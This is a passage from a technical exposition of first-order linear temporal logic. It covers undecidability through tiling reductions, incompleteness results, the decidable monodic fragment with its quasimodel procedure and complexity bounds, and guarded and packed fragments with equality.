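The formula for tilings uses only the variables x and y, but it has a binary predicate, R, and many unary ones. Hodkinson and colleagues proved that satisfiability is still Σ¹₁-hard with two variables, no binary predicates and an unlimited number of unary predicates.

Rybakov and Shkatov show how to do without R by adapting an idea that Saul Kripke published in 1962. Take two new unary predicates, A and B, and write ◇(A(x) ∧ B(y)) wherever the formula has R(x, y). A moment at which A is true only of a, and B only of b, then records the pair (a, b). Kripke could give every pair a possible world of its own. On a trace the pairs have to take turns, and each pair has to come up again and again, because ◇ looks only forwards and R must still hold at late moments. For the tiling, the objects are the natural numbers, and a suitable schedule is

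0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, …

Whenever the schedule reaches n, let A be true only of n and B only of n+1. Every number comes back infinitely often, so at every moment ◇(A(x) ∧ B(y)) is true of exactly the pairs (n, n+1), which are the pairs that R contained. A language with only unary predicates can therefore still express relations, by applying a temporal operator to a formula with two free variables.

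The last step replaces all the unary predicates with a single one, P. Rybakov and Shkatov spread each row of the grid over a block of several moments. P is true of no object at the first moment of a block and of every object at the next two. This pattern occurs nowhere else, so a formula describing it is true only where a block begins. Each remaining moment in the block stands for one of the old predicates, and P is true there of the objects that had that predicate. With two tile types there are four old predicates (two for tiles, plus A and B), so each block has seven moments. Moving up one row then takes seven ○ operators instead of one.

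Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-hard even with only two variables and one unary predicate, over both constant and expanding domains. The one-variable fragment is decidable. Every formula in it is monodic, because no temporal operator can have two free variables in its scope.

The logic remains undecidable without the ○ operator. Rybakov and Shkatov's *Algorithmic properties of first-order modal logics of the natural number line* proves this with □, meaning "at every later moment", as the only temporal operator. Their formula marks each moment with its own object and requires the marks to follow one another in the order of R. The next moment is then the one whose mark is the neighbour of the present mark. This version needs two variables and two unary predicates, and their later paper on linear Kripke frames replaces one of the predicates with a proposition. That paper also proves undecidability for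 time modelled on the rational or the real numbers, but with a much weaker lower bound that ordinary first-order logic already meets.

### One relation that never changes

Some languages let a specification declare a relation rigid. If R is rigid, neighbours remain neighbours by definition, so the persistence conjunct is unnecessary. Every remaining conjunct has at most one free variable under each temporal operator. A specification can therefore look monodic and still have the full difficulty of FO-LTL, because the declaration replaces the persistence conjunct. Konev, Wolter and Zakharyaschev state the corresponding result that, with two variables, unary predicates and one constant binary relation, the valid formulas are not recursively enumerable.

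Some logics with rigid binary relations are still decidable. In these logics, a formula cannot refer to all objects at once and can only move from an object to its R-neighbours, as in "some neighbour of this object has property P". Each step uses up one operator, so a formula of fixed length constrains only a limited part of the grid. Decision procedures exist for many such logics, including temporal versions of description logics, though their running time often exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials.

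Adding either an operator meaning "for every object" or a transitive relation removes this protection. The first immediately makes the logic undecidable. If a relation R is transitive, R(x, y) and R(y, z) together imply R(x, z), so a single step along R reaches objects at any distance, and one operator can again impose a condition on infinitely many columns. Over constant domains, even one fixed transitive relation makes the logic undecidable, and in some cases Π¹₁-complete.

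The result is slightly weaker for expanding domains. If the domain is finite at every moment but may grow, Konev, Wolter and Zakharyaschev prove that the valid formulas of these transitive logics are recursively enumerable but undecidable. If the domain also stops growing at some point, the version without ○ is decidable, while the version with ○ is not even recursively enumerable. For infinite expanding domains, they prove undecidability with "eventually" as the only temporal operator and leave open whether the valid formulas are recursively enumerable.

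### Earlier proofs of incompleteness

Logicians knew that first-order temporal logic has no complete proof system well before the work on two-variable fragments. Szalas and Holenderski (1988), in *Incompleteness of first-order temporal logic with until*, give one proof that needs no tiles. It relies on a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, that the first-order sentences true in every *finite* structure are not recursively enumerable, and on the fact that temporal logic can express that a domain is finite. One way to express it uses a new predicate, Seen, and these conditions:

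- ∀x ¬Seen(x)
- □∀x∀y(¬Seen(x) ∧ ¬Seen(y) ∧ ○Seen(x) ∧ ○Seen(y) → x = y)
- ◇∀x Seen(x)

Consider three conditions on the predicate Seen: initially no object is seen, at most one new object becomes seen at each step, and at some moment every object is seen. At most m objects can be seen after m steps, so the domain must be finite. Conversely, any finite domain can satisfy the conditions if its objects become seen one at a time. Let Fin be the conjunction of the three conditions, and let ψ be an ordinary first-order sentence that does not contain Seen. Over constant domains, Fin → ψ is valid exactly when ψ is true in every finite structure. A complete proof system for FO-LTL with equality would therefore make it possible to enumerate all first-order sentences true in every finite structure, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out.

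Szalas and Holenderski also prove a stronger result by reducing the complement of the halting problem to validity, using formulas whose only symbol is equality. The set of valid formulas in their logic is therefore not recursively enumerable, however small the vocabulary.

The results from this period differ mainly in which language features they require. According to *Incompleteness of a First-order Gödel Logic and some Temporal Logics of Programs* (Baaz, Leitsch and Zach, 1996), the first proofs by Szalas and by Fred Kröger concerned a logic with □ and ○ and needed two binary function symbols. These symbols are unnecessary if the logic has "until" or variables whose values can change over time. Baaz and colleagues show that □ alone is enough for incompleteness, though their formulas contain the vocabulary of arithmetic. Merz shows that validity is Π¹₁-complete if the language has at least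 binary predicates, even rigid ones, but decidable if it has only rigid unary predicates and neither functions nor equality.

An incomplete proof system can still prove a great deal. *The power of temporal proofs* (Abadi, 1989) compares several systems for temporal logic and gives a short valid formula that a typical one cannot prove. It then adds rules for defining auxiliary predicates. One of the simple systems it describes is as powerful as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, which is incomplete but proves most ordinary theorems of number theory. The extended systems are complete only for a nonstandard semantics. Under the standard semantics, where the moments are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, no system that a program can run proves every valid formula.

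### What can still be checked

The theorem concerns satisfiability and validity for whole classes of formulas, and individual formulas in those classes can still be easy to decide. For example, the assistant's rule, ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), is satisfiable because it holds on any trace in which nobody asks for anything. Rybakov and Shkatov point out that ordinary first-order logic has long been used successfully in computer science despite being undecidable, and that no application needs all of a logic's expressive power.

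Σ¹₁-hardness also depends on infinite traces. If the trace length is fixed in advance, we can translate an FO-LTL formula into an ordinary first-order formula by making a separate copy of each predicate for each moment. A two-variable formula still has two variables after translation, and satisfiability for two-variable first-order formulas is decidable. A program can therefore check length 1, then length 2, and so on. It will eventually find a satisfying finite trace if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

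Finite domains also need separate treatment. With finitely many objects, the sequence of neighbours a₀, a₁, a₂, … can be chosen to end in a loop, so the formula captures only tilings whose columns eventually repeat. Rybakov and Shkatov note that their reduction does not work over finite domains, and they leave open which minimal fragments are undecidable there.

Evaluating a formula on one recorded trace with finitely many objects remains straightforward, even if the formula tracks pairs of objects over time. A program works backwards from the last moment, as in the propositional case, but keeps a truth value for every assignment of objects to the free variables. To check that a relation persists among 100 objects over 1,000 moments, it checks 10,000 pairs at each moment, about ten million in total. A program can also evaluate a formula on an infinite trace over finitely many objects if the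 trace eventually repeats a fixed block of states, because the truth values then repeat too.

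## The monodic fragment and why it is decidable

A formula is *monodic* if every subformula whose main operator is temporal has at most one free variable. This rules out the condition □∀x∀y(R(x, y) → ○R(x, y)), which the tiling proof needs to carry pairs of objects from one moment to the next. It also rules out Req(x) U Done(y), because the variables on both sides of U count together. In *Decidable fragments of first-order temporal logics*, Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2000) proved that satisfiability for monodic formulas is decidable as long as some algorithm can handle their first-order part. They describe each moment of a trace in one of finitely many ways, however many objects there are.

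### Testing formulas

To apply the definition, take each temporal operator together with everything it governs, and count the variables that no quantifier inside that part binds.

| Formula | Most free variables under one operator | Monodic? |
|---|---|---|
| □∀x(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)) | x | yes |
| □∀x(Req(x) → ◇∃y Assigned(x, y)) | x | yes |
| □∀x∀y(Assigned(x, y) → ◇Done(x)) | x | yes |
| □∀x(Assigned(x, anna) → ○Assigned(x, anna)) | x | yes |
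| □∀x∀y(Assigned(x, y) → ○Assigned(x, y)) | x and y | no |
| ∀x∀y ◇(Ready(x) ∧ Ready(y)) | x and y | no |

Constants do not count as variables, so a monodic formula can require Anna to keep her requests. The same rule stated for every worker is not monodic.

The formula about reviewers from Artale and colleagues has two variables and a binary predicate, yet it is monodic:

∀x(Reviewer(x) → ◇□∀y(Submission(y) ∧ reviews(x, y) → ◇Evaluated(y))).

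In ◇Evaluated(y), only y is free. The parts that begin with □ and with the first ◇ contain both variables, but ∀y binds y inside them, so only x is free. The predicate *reviews* can link two objects here because the link matters at only one moment. If we replace Evaluated(y) with evaluated(x, y), so that each reviewer has to evaluate the submission personally, the last ◇ applies to a formula with two free variables, and the whole formula is no longer monodic.

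Whether a formula is monodic depends on how it is written, not on its meaning. For example, ∃y ◇Assigned(x, y) and ◇∃y Assigned(x, y) are equivalent over constant domains, but only the second is monodic.

Monodic formulas are also easy to confuse with monadic ones, which have only unary predicates. The last formula in the table is monadic but not monodic, and the formula about reviewers is monodic but not monadic.

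### The condition on the first-order part

Being monodic is not enough for decidability, because a formula without temporal operators is trivially monodic, so the fragment contains all of ordinary first-order logic, which is undecidable. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the first-order part. *A general automata model for first-order temporal logics (extended version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2024) states it for a language with predicates and rigid constants but no equality and no other function symbols. If satisfiability is decidable for a class of first-order sentences in this language, it is also decidable for the monodic formulas built on that class.

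"Built on" means that the first-order sentences that remain after one removes the temporal subformulas belong to the class. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* lists the guarded, two-variable and monadic fragments as suitable choices. Each is decidable in ordinary first-order logic and stays decidable when one adds temporal operators monodically. The tiling results show that the two-variable and monadic fragments become undecidable if one adds temporal operators freely.

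Hodkinson and colleagues proved the theorem in three ways, according to *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic*. The first proof translates the problem into monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of moments. Julius Richard Büchi had shown in 1962 that this logic is decidable over the natural numbers. The second proof analyses traces over the natural numbers directly, and the third builds a model from pieces in finitely many steps. The theorem also covers other kinds of time and has a version for finite domains.

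### Separating time from objects

For a fixed object, Req(x), Done(x) and ◇Done(x) are each true or false at every moment, so the object's history resembles a trace of propositional LTL. In a monodic formula, every temporal subformula has at most one free variable, so we can track its truth along a single object's history. Relations between objects matter only within a single moment, where ordinary first-order logic can handle them. The decision procedure treats the histories and the individual moments separately, then checks that they are compatible.

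Mamouras (2009), in *First-order Temporal Logic with Fixpoint Operators over the Natural Numbers*, sets out the procedure in detail. It begins by replacing each outermost temporal subformula with a new symbol, its *surrogate*. The surrogate is a unary predicate if the subformula has one free variable, and a proposition if it has none. In the formula about reviewers, let Settled(x) replace ◇□∀y(…) and let Due(y) replace ◇Evaluated(y). The whole formula becomes

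∀x(Reviewer(x) → Settled(x)),

and the part after □ becomes

∀y(Submission(y) ∧ reviews(x, y) → Due(y)).

Both are ordinary first-order formulas. Settled and Due are predicates like any others, and nothing yet connects them to what happens later. A temporal subformula with two free variables would need a binary surrogate, and the procedure would then have to track pairs of objects through time.

### Types and the 31 sets

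A *type* is a complete description of one object at one moment, relative to the formula. For every subformula with at most one free variable, the type contains either that subformula or its negation. With n such subformulas there are at most 2ⁿ types, and usually fewer, because some combinations are contradictory.

For the assistant's rule, □∀x(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), only Req(x), Done(x) and ◇Done(x) can vary. The rule itself is true at every moment of any trace that satisfies it, and so is the implication inside it. Three formulas give eight combinations. Two of them have Done without ◇Done, which is impossible because ◇ includes the present. A third has Req without ◇Done, which would break the rule. Five types remain:

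| Type | Req | Done | ◇Done | What the object's next type can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | no | no | no | idle |
| waiting | no | no | yes | any except idle |
| done | no | yes | yes | any |
| requested | yes | no | yes | any except idle |
| instant | yes | yes | yes | any |

The last column follows from the meaning of ◇. If ◇Done is true of an object and Done is not, then ◇Done must still be true at the next moment. If ◇Done is false, it stays false, so an idle object never comes in again. A waiting object may be a request that is already pending or one that has not come in yet, because types contain no information about the past.

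The procedure then describes each moment by the set of types that objects have at that moment, without recording how many objects have each type or which ones they are. Five types have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and the empty one is ruled out because the domain is never empty, so 31 sets are enough to describe every moment of every trace that satisfies the rule. For instance, {waiting, done} describes a moment when the assistant completes something while something else waits, whether the domain has two objects or infinitely many.

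The smallest DFA for this rule over 20 requests has over a million states, but it serves a different purpose from the 31 sets. A DFA reads a trace as it unfolds. A program watching an unfinished run cannot tell which types the objects have, because a type contains ◇Done, which depends on the future. The 31 sets are useful for checking satisfiability, where the task is to find out whether a suitable trace could exist.

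With n subformulas, there are at most 2ⁿ types and therefore at most 2^(2ⁿ) sets of types. If the formula contains constants, the description of a moment also includes the type of each constant.

### Checking a set with first-order logic

Some sets of types cannot occur at any moment. Let t(x) be the conjunction of all the formulas in type t, with surrogates in place of temporal subformulas. For a set with types t₁, …, tₖ, the procedure writes the sentence

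∃x t₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ∃x tₖ(x) ∧ ∀x(t₁(x) ∨ … ∨ tₖ(x)).

The sentence is true when every type in the set belongs to some object and no object has any other type. The set is *realisable* if the sentence is satisfiable. The sentence has no temporal operators, so an algorithm for the first-order part can decide whether it is satisfiable, and this step uses the theorem's condition.

All 31 sets for the assistant's rule are realisable, because the rule has only unary predicates and one can simply take one object for each type. With a binary predicate the check can fail. In the example of the reviewers, suppose one type in a set contains

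∃y(Submission(y) ∧ reviews(x, y) ∧ ¬Due(y)),

so this reviewer has a submission that nobody will ever evaluate. If every type in the set also contains Due, no object can be that submission, and the set is not realisable. A set also fails if its types disagree about a formula with no free variables, since such a formula is either true or false at the moment as a whole.

### Following one object through time

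The surrogates get their temporal meaning back when the procedure links moments together. A *run* is a possible history of one object. It picks one type from the set at each moment, subject to these conditions:

- ○ψ is in the present type exactly when ψ is in the next one.
- ◇ψ is in the present type exactly when ψ is in it too or ◇ψ is in the next one.
- φ U ψ is in the present type exactly when ψ is in it too, or φ is in it and φ U ψ is in the next one.
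- Whenever ◇ψ or φ U ψ is in a type, ψ is in that type or in a later one.

The last condition is needed because the others allow indefinite delay. An object that has type "requested" at every moment satisfies the condition for ◇ at each step, since ◇Done is always in its next type. But the assistant never completes it, so this history is not a run.

A *quasimodel* is an infinite sequence of realisable sets in which every type at every moment lies on some run. If there are constants, the types of each constant must also form a run. The sequence {requested}, {requested}, {requested}, … is not a quasimodel, for the reason just given. The sequence that repeats {requested, done} forever is a quasimodel, because an object can alternate between the two types, starting with either.

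### From a quasimodel back to a trace

A monodic sentence is satisfiable exactly when it has a quasimodel whose first set makes it true. A trace that satisfies the sentence gives such a quasimodel directly. The set for each moment contains the types that occur at that moment, and the runs are the histories of the trace's objects.

The other direction takes more work, because a quasimodel contains no objects. Each realisable set has a first-order structure, but the structures for different moments may not match. For example, there might be three objects of type "done" at one moment and only one at the next, even though every run that is at "done" at the first moment stays there.

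The solution is to copy objects. Without equality, adding a copy of an object with exactly the same properties and relations as the original doesn't change the truth value of any sentence. We can therefore enlarge the structure for each moment until every type in it has countably infinitely many objects. Next we choose a run through each type at each moment and take countably infinitely many copies of every chosen run. At each moment, every type then has as many runs passing through it as it has objects, so we can pair them one to one. The copies of the runs become the objects of the trace. By induction on the length of formulas, each surrogate is true of exactly the same objects as the temporal subformula it replaces.

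The pairing at one moment is independent of the pairing at the next. If Anna is responsible for request 7 in the structure for moment 3, she need not be responsible for it at moment 4. This is not a problem for a monodic formula, because it cannot require a relation between two variable objects to persist. If the language had a rigid relation, that relation would have to link the same pairs at every moment, which independent pairings could not guarantee.

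Copying also fails if the language has equality. A formula can then state that exactly one request is the newest, and a second copy would make it false. Mamouras identifies copying as the step that does not extend to equality, and adding equality makes the monodic fragment undecidable unless the quantifiers are restricted further, as in the packed fragment. When the number of objects of each type matters, the 2025 work on non-rigid constants by Artale and colleagues tracks it with multisets instead of sets.

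Function symbols raise a similar problem. A term such as f(x) has only one free variable but refers to a second object. If f is rigid, meaning that its values never change over time, f(x) can stand for the column to the right of column x at every moment, and the condition that neighbouring tiles match becomes □∀x(Pₜ(x) → Besideₜ(f(x))). This formula is monodic, yet together with the other conditions it encodes the infinite grid. Hussak (2008) shows in *Decidable cases of first-order temporal logic with functions* that a single rigid function makes the logic not recursively enumerable. The monadic monodic fragment without equality remains decidable with functions whose values can change over time. It also remains decidable with rigid functions if no two different terms contain variables bound by the same quantifier. The tiling condition violates this restriction because x and f(x) both contain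 the variable bound by ∀x.

### A search that ends

Since there are only finitely many sets of types, it is enough to look for a quasimodel with a finite opening followed by a block of sets that repeats forever. Mamouras builds a Büchi automaton that accepts the sequences of sets that can form a quasimodel, then checks whether the automaton accepts any sequence.

In small cases one can do the search by hand, checking that the sequence meets two conditions. First, every type in a set must have a possible successor in the next set and, except at moment 0, a possible predecessor in the previous one. Second, every type that contains ◇ψ must either contain ψ or have a path through the later sets to a type that does. If a type contains several unfulfilled formulas of this kind, a run can fulfil them one after another, because each one remains in the object's type until it is fulfilled.

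For the assistant's rule alone, the set {idle} repeated forever is a quasimodel, corresponding to a trace where nobody asks for anything. Suppose we add the conditions ∃x Req(x) and □∀x ¬Done(x), so that a request comes in at the start and the assistant never completes anything. The second condition rules out the types "done" and "instant", leaving three types and seven non-empty sets of types. The first set must contain "requested". From there an object can only go to "requested" or "waiting", and neither contains Done. No sequence of the seven sets is a quasimodel, so the three conditions are jointly unsatisfiable, whatever the number of objects.

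The same search can find traces that need infinitely many objects. Consider

□∃x Req(x) ∧ □∀x(Req(x) → ¬○◇Req(x)),

which requires that something come in at every moment and that nothing come in twice. Here the relevant formulas about an object are Req(x), ◇Req(x) and ○◇Req(x), and only three combinations are possible:

- An *upcoming* object will come in later. Its next type is upcoming or arriving.
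- An *arriving* object is coming in now. Its next type is over.
- An object that is *over* will not come in now or later. Its next type is over.

The set {upcoming, arriving, over}, repeated at every moment, is a quasimodel because every type has a possible successor and predecessor in the set, each upcoming object can arrive, and something is always arriving. The same set describes every moment of the trace, even though each request arrives only once and the domain must be infinite.

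If the domain must be finite, the procedure has to look for a quasimodel with finitely many runs in which every set is realisable by a finite structure. The last example has no such quasimodel because it needs infinitely many objects. Mamouras proves the same upper bounds on complexity for finite domains as for arbitrary ones.

The results above assume that each object has a single future. In branching-time logics such as CTL*, a formula can compare several possible continuations of the same moment. *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic* reports that even the one-variable fragment of such logics is undecidable. Decidability can be recovered by applying quantifiers over objects only to formulas whose truth does not depend on which continuation occurs, and applying temporal operators and quantifiers over continuations only to formulas with at most one free variable.

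### How much memory the search needs

A set of types takes one bit for each possible type, so with n subformulas it takes up to 2ⁿ bits. The search can guess the sequence one set at a time and check each set against the previous one, so it does not have to store the whole sequence. It also keeps a copy of the set where the repeating block began and a record of which formulas of the form ◇ψ or φ U ψ are still unfulfilled. Savitch's theorem turns such a guessing procedure into a deterministic one that uses the square of the memory, so the total stays exponential in the length of the formula, provided that the first-order check also fits into that space.

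This gives an EXPSPACE upper bound, which is tight for several fragments. *On the computational complexity of decidable fragments of first-order linear temporal logics* (Hodkinson, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2003) proves that satisfiability on infinite traces is EXPSPACE-complete for the one-variable fragment, even if □ is the only temporal operator. This result answered a question Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi raised in 1989.

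| Fragment | Satisfiability on infinite traces |
|---|---|
| propositional LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| one variable | EXPSPACE-complete |
| monodic with two variables | EXPSPACE-complete |
| monodic and monadic | EXPSPACE-complete |
| monodic and packed | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The lower bound comes from another tiling problem, in which the tiles must fill a corridor 2ⁿ columns wide instead of an infinite grid. A list of n yes-or-no facts is enough to number the columns in binary, so a short formula can describe a very wide corridor. This proof needs only one variable and, unlike the undecidability proof, no relation that persists between columns.

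Adding monodic temporal operators to the packed fragment, whose quantifiers are restricted by atoms, does not raise its worst-case complexity. Mamouras shows that the complexity of the resulting logic falls to EXPSPACE-complete if the number of variables or the number of arguments per predicate has a fixed limit.

Abbreviations can raise the complexity further. If the language allows ○ᵏ for "k moments from now", with k written in binary, the formula ○¹⁰⁰⁰Done(x) needs ten binary digits instead of a thousand copies of ○. *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic* shows that with this notation the one-variable, two-variable monodic and monadic monodic fragments are 2EXPSPACE-complete, so checking a formula of length n can take memory of up to 2^(2^p(n)) for a polynomial p. A specification with long numerical deadlines can therefore be much harder to check than its length suggests.

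Other extensions do not have this effect. Mamouras adds fixpoint operators, which let a formula refer back to itself. For example, νX(Done(x) ∧ ○○X) is true if x is complete now and the whole formula is true again two moments later, so it describes an object that is complete at every second moment. Ordinary LTL cannot express this. No quantifier may stand between νX and the X that refers back to it, because the evaluation could then switch to a different object partway through, much as it could if a temporal operator were applied to a formula with two free variables. Under this condition, the fixpoint versions of the one-variable, two-variable and monadic monodic fragments are still EXPSPACE-complete.

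The worst case can require an impractical amount of memory. With 10 subformulas there are up to 1,024 types, and a set of types fits in 128 bytes. With 40, a single set could take 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes. Real specifications usually have far fewer consistent types, as the assistant's rule does, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### A complete proof system

Unlike full FO-LTL, the monodic fragment without equality also has a complete proof system. *Axiomatizing the monodic fragment of first-order temporal logic* (Wolter and Zakharyaschev, 2002) constructs one with finitely many axiom schemes and rules. It proves every valid formula in the fragment, including formulas whose first-order part is undecidable.

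The monodic fragment is undecidable but has a complete proof system, as does ordinary first-order logic. A given monodic formula has only finitely many sets of types, and for each set that is not realisable, a first-order prover will eventually refute the corresponding sentence. A program can run the prover on all the sets in parallel, delete each set whose sentence is refuted, and check after each deletion whether the remaining sets still allow a quasimodel. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the remaining sets will eventually allow no quasimodel, which confirms that it is unsatisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, the program may run forever, because it has no general way to determine whether more sets will be deleted. The unsatisfiable monodic formulas are therefore recursively enumerable, and so are the valid ones.

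| Logic, without equality | Satisfiability decidable? | Complete proof system? |
|---|---|---|
| full FO-LTL | no | no |
| monodic fragment | no | yes |
| monodic fragment with two variables | yes | yes |

Quasimodels can also be used to prove completeness. *Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems* (2014) does this for logics that describe what several agents know as time passes. The proof starts from a monodic formula that the axioms do not refute, finds a set of types, consistent with the axioms, in which the formula is true, and extends this set to a quasimodel. The sets of types are realisable because first-order logic is complete, so any first-order sentence that the axioms do not refute has a model.

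With equality, Wolter and Zakharyaschev show, the valid monodic formulas are no longer recursively enumerable, so no complete proof system exists for them.

### A proof with automata

The proof through monadic second-order logic relies on Büchi's theorem, which is difficult to prove. Geatti and colleagues give a more elementary proof for finite traces, using first-order automata, whose states are collections of objects with predicates on them. They translate an FO-LTL formula into such an automaton by storing surrogates in the state. Each surrogate replaces a temporal subformula and has one argument for each of the subformula's free variables, so a monodic formula gives an automaton whose state has only propositions and unary predicates.

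For the assistant's rule, the state needs one unary predicate, Owed, which is true of an object when the rest of the trace includes a completion of that object. At each moment of the trace, the automaton checks that every object that comes in is either complete at that moment or Owed afterwards. At the end of the trace, Owed must be false of every object.

Without equality, unary predicates cannot distinguish two objects that have the same properties. The objects in a state therefore fall into finitely many classes, and only which classes are non-empty matters. Owed gives two classes, so either every object is owed, none is, or some are and some are not. Geatti and colleagues record this information with propositions, which turns the infinite collection of states into a finite one. We can decide whether the new automaton accepts any trace if satisfiability is decidable for the first-order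 sentences on its transitions.

They describe the old and new automata as equivalent, but the two cannot always accept exactly the same traces. Any finite automaton for the assistant's rule over n objects, even a nondeterministic one, needs at least 2ⁿ states, whereas the number of states in the new automaton does not depend on n. Decidability requires only that the new automaton accept at least one trace if and only if the old one does. As with quasimodels, the finite description is enough to determine whether a satisfying trace exists, but not to recognise every such trace.

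On finite traces, we don't need to look for a repeating block, because the condition on the last state already ensures that nothing remains unfulfilled. Geatti and colleagues leave infinite traces to future work. They note that the original proof is more general, since it also covers time modelled on the rational or real numbers.

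## Guarded quantifiers, equality and counting

The decision method for monodic formulas copies objects, which fails when the language has equality, because a formula can then require that there be only one of something. Many specifications, such as "anyone except Anna" and "at most one request at a time", need equality because they compare objects. Equality can stay in the language if the quantifiers are restricted so that a formula compares the values of two variables only when some relation already links them.

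### Guarded, loosely guarded and packed formulas

A first-order formula is *guarded* if every quantifier in it has one of the forms

∃y(G ∧ ψ) and ∀y(G → ψ),

where y can stand for several variables, and G, the guard, is an atom that contains all the free variables of ψ. For example, the rule that workers can read the requests assigned to them is guarded:

□∀x∀y(Assigned(x, y) → CanRead(y, x)).

The rule that every worker can read every request, □∀x∀y(Req(x) ∧ Worker(y) → CanRead(y, x)), is not guarded, because neither Req(x) nor Worker(y) contains both variables. If x is the only free variable in the quantified formula ψ, x = x can always serve as the guard, so the quantifier needs no other.

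Hajnal Andréka, Johan van Benthem and István Németi introduced the guarded fragment in the 1990s. According to *The Guarded Fragment*, by Areces, Monz and colleagues, one of the main motives was to explain why modal logics, whose operators quantify only over related points, are so often decidable.

A *loose* guard is a conjunction of atoms. Each variable that the quantifier binds must occur together with every other bound variable, and with every free variable of ψ, in at least one of the atoms. Let Waits(x, y) mean that worker x is waiting for worker y. Then

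□¬∃x∃y∃z(Waits(x, y) ∧ Waits(y, z) ∧ Waits(z, x))

rules out a deadlock among three workers. No atom contains all three variables, but each pair of variables has an atom of its own, so the formula is loosely guarded. The corresponding formula for a circle of four workers is not, because workers on opposite sides of the circle never occur in the same atom.

The *packed* fragment is slightly more general still. As Marx, in *Taming first order logic*, defines it, any two free variables of ψ must occur together in some conjunct of the guard, and a conjunct may begin with ∃. If Shares(j, x, y) means that workers x and y share job j, an example is

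□∀x∀y∀z(∃j Shares(j, x, y) ∧ ∃j Shares(j, y, z) ∧ ∃j Shares(j, x, z) → Lead(x) ∨ Lead(y) ∨ Lead(z)).

This requires that if every two of three workers share a job, at least one of the three is a team leader. Different pairs can share different jobs. Moving the jobs into the main quantifier would break the loose guard, because the job that x and y share need not occur in any atom with z.

All of these guards make quantification local. Marx gives the example of a company president who announces that everybody in the company loves each other, but means everybody within the same unit. To make this precise, we call certain pairs of objects close. Every object must be close to itself and to every named object, and objects that stand in a relation to each other must be close. We then restrict the quantifiers to groups in which every two objects are close. Marx proves that packed sentences keep their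 truth value under this restriction, and that any first-order sentence that always keeps its truth value is equivalent to a packed one.

This locality also helps with decidability, because a satisfiable loosely guarded formula always has a roughly tree-shaped model that a decision procedure can look for. Areces and colleagues report Erich Grädel's result that satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete for both guarded and loosely guarded formulas. The complexity drops to EXPTIME-complete (a single exponential in time) if the number of variables or the number of arguments per predicate has a fixed limit.

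### Guards without the monodic condition

A guard links objects at one moment, but it does not stop a temporal operator from carrying the linked objects to the next moment. The formula that encodes recurrent tilings shows that this is enough for undecidability, since every conjunct of it has a guarded form:

| Conjunct of the tiling formula | Guard |
|---|---|
| □∀x One(x) | x = x |
| □∀x(Pₜ(x) → ○Aboveₜ(x)) | Pₜ(x) |
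| ∀x∃y R(x, y) | x = x for ∀x, and R(x, y) for ∃y |
| □∀x∀y(R(x, y) → (Pₜ(x) → Besideₜ(y))) | R(x, y) |
| □∀x∀y(R(x, y) → ○R(x, y)) | R(x, y) |
| ∃x □◇P₀(x) | x = x |

Satisfiability for guarded FO-LTL is therefore Σ¹₁-hard, as it is for the full logic. The rule that a request stays with its worker is also guarded, and only the monodic condition excludes it.

Another idea would be to treat moments as objects and translate the temporal operators into guarded first-order logic. Areces and colleagues note that the translation of "until" is loosely guarded, though not guarded. For φ U ψ at moment t it is, in essence,

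∃v(t < v ∧ ψ(v) ∧ ∀u(t < u ∧ u < v → φ(u))).

This translation does not give a decision procedure for temporal specifications, because the order of time is transitive and transitivity is a well-known obstacle for guarded logics. The formula for transitivity, ∀t∀u∀v(t < u ∧ u < v → t < v), is not guarded because no atom before the arrow contains both t and v.

### Adding equality to the monodic guarded fragment

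Konev, Degtyarev and Fisher, in *Handling Equality in Monodic Temporal Resolution*, define a fragment that combines both restrictions. Every quantifier has a guard, every temporal operator applies to a formula with at most one free variable, equations count as atoms, and constants are rigid. Two rules that belong to the fragment are

- □∀x(Approves(x) → x = anna), which allows nobody except Anna to approve anything, and
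- □∀x∀y(Delegates(x, y) → y = anna ∨ Senior(y)), which allows workers to delegate only to Anna or to senior staff.

Some rules that require two people to be different can be written without equality. Suppose that Approves here takes the request as its second argument, and that sending and approving are recorded at the same moment. Then "The person who sends a request is not the person who approves it" can be written as □∀x∀r(Sends(x, r) → ¬Approves(x, r)). This formula is guarded by Sends(x, r) and avoids comparing two people, x and y, whom no guard links.

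The combination is decidable. *Monodic Packed Fragment with Equality is Decidable* (Hodkinson 2002) proves this for the larger packed fragment with "until" and its past counterpart "since", both for domains of any size and when only finite domains are allowed. *Complexity of monodic guarded fragments over linear and real time* (Hodkinson 2006) shows that satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete for both the guarded and the packed fragment with equality, over linear time in general and over several particular kinds of time. For finite domains, the result includes the natural numbers, the timeline of ordinary infinite traces. Mamouras obtains the same bound over the natural numbers for arbitrary domains. Temporal operators raise the complexity, from EXPTIME to EXPSPACE, only when the number of variables or arguments has a fixed limit.

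The fragment also allows a kind of recursion over objects. For example, a specification may require that every chain of delegation lead back, in finitely many steps, to someone who received no delegation. Ordinary first-order logic cannot express this, but a least fixpoint can, by defining the smallest set W that contains a worker whenever it contains everyone who delegates to that worker. Workers with no delegators enter W first, then those who receive work only from them, and so on. A worker whose chain of delegators goes back forever never enters. Mamouras proves that the monodic guarded and loosely guarded fragments with equality remain 2EXPTIME-complete over arbitrary domains with such fixpoints added.

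Equality doesn't break the decision method here, because we can copy the whole structure at a given moment instead of copying objects one at a time. We make infinitely many copies that share only the named objects. No relation links unnamed objects in different copies, so a packed formula never compares them, and it has the same truth value in the enlarged structure as in the original. Each unnamed object now shares its type with infinitely many others, as the decision method requires to join the moments into a trace.

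### Why "at most one" is different

Without guards, adding equality to the monodic fragment makes the set of valid formulas not recursively enumerable. Wolter and Zakharyaschev proved this for the monodic fragment, and Degtyarev, Fisher and Lisitsa proved in 2002 that it holds even with only two variables and unary predicates.

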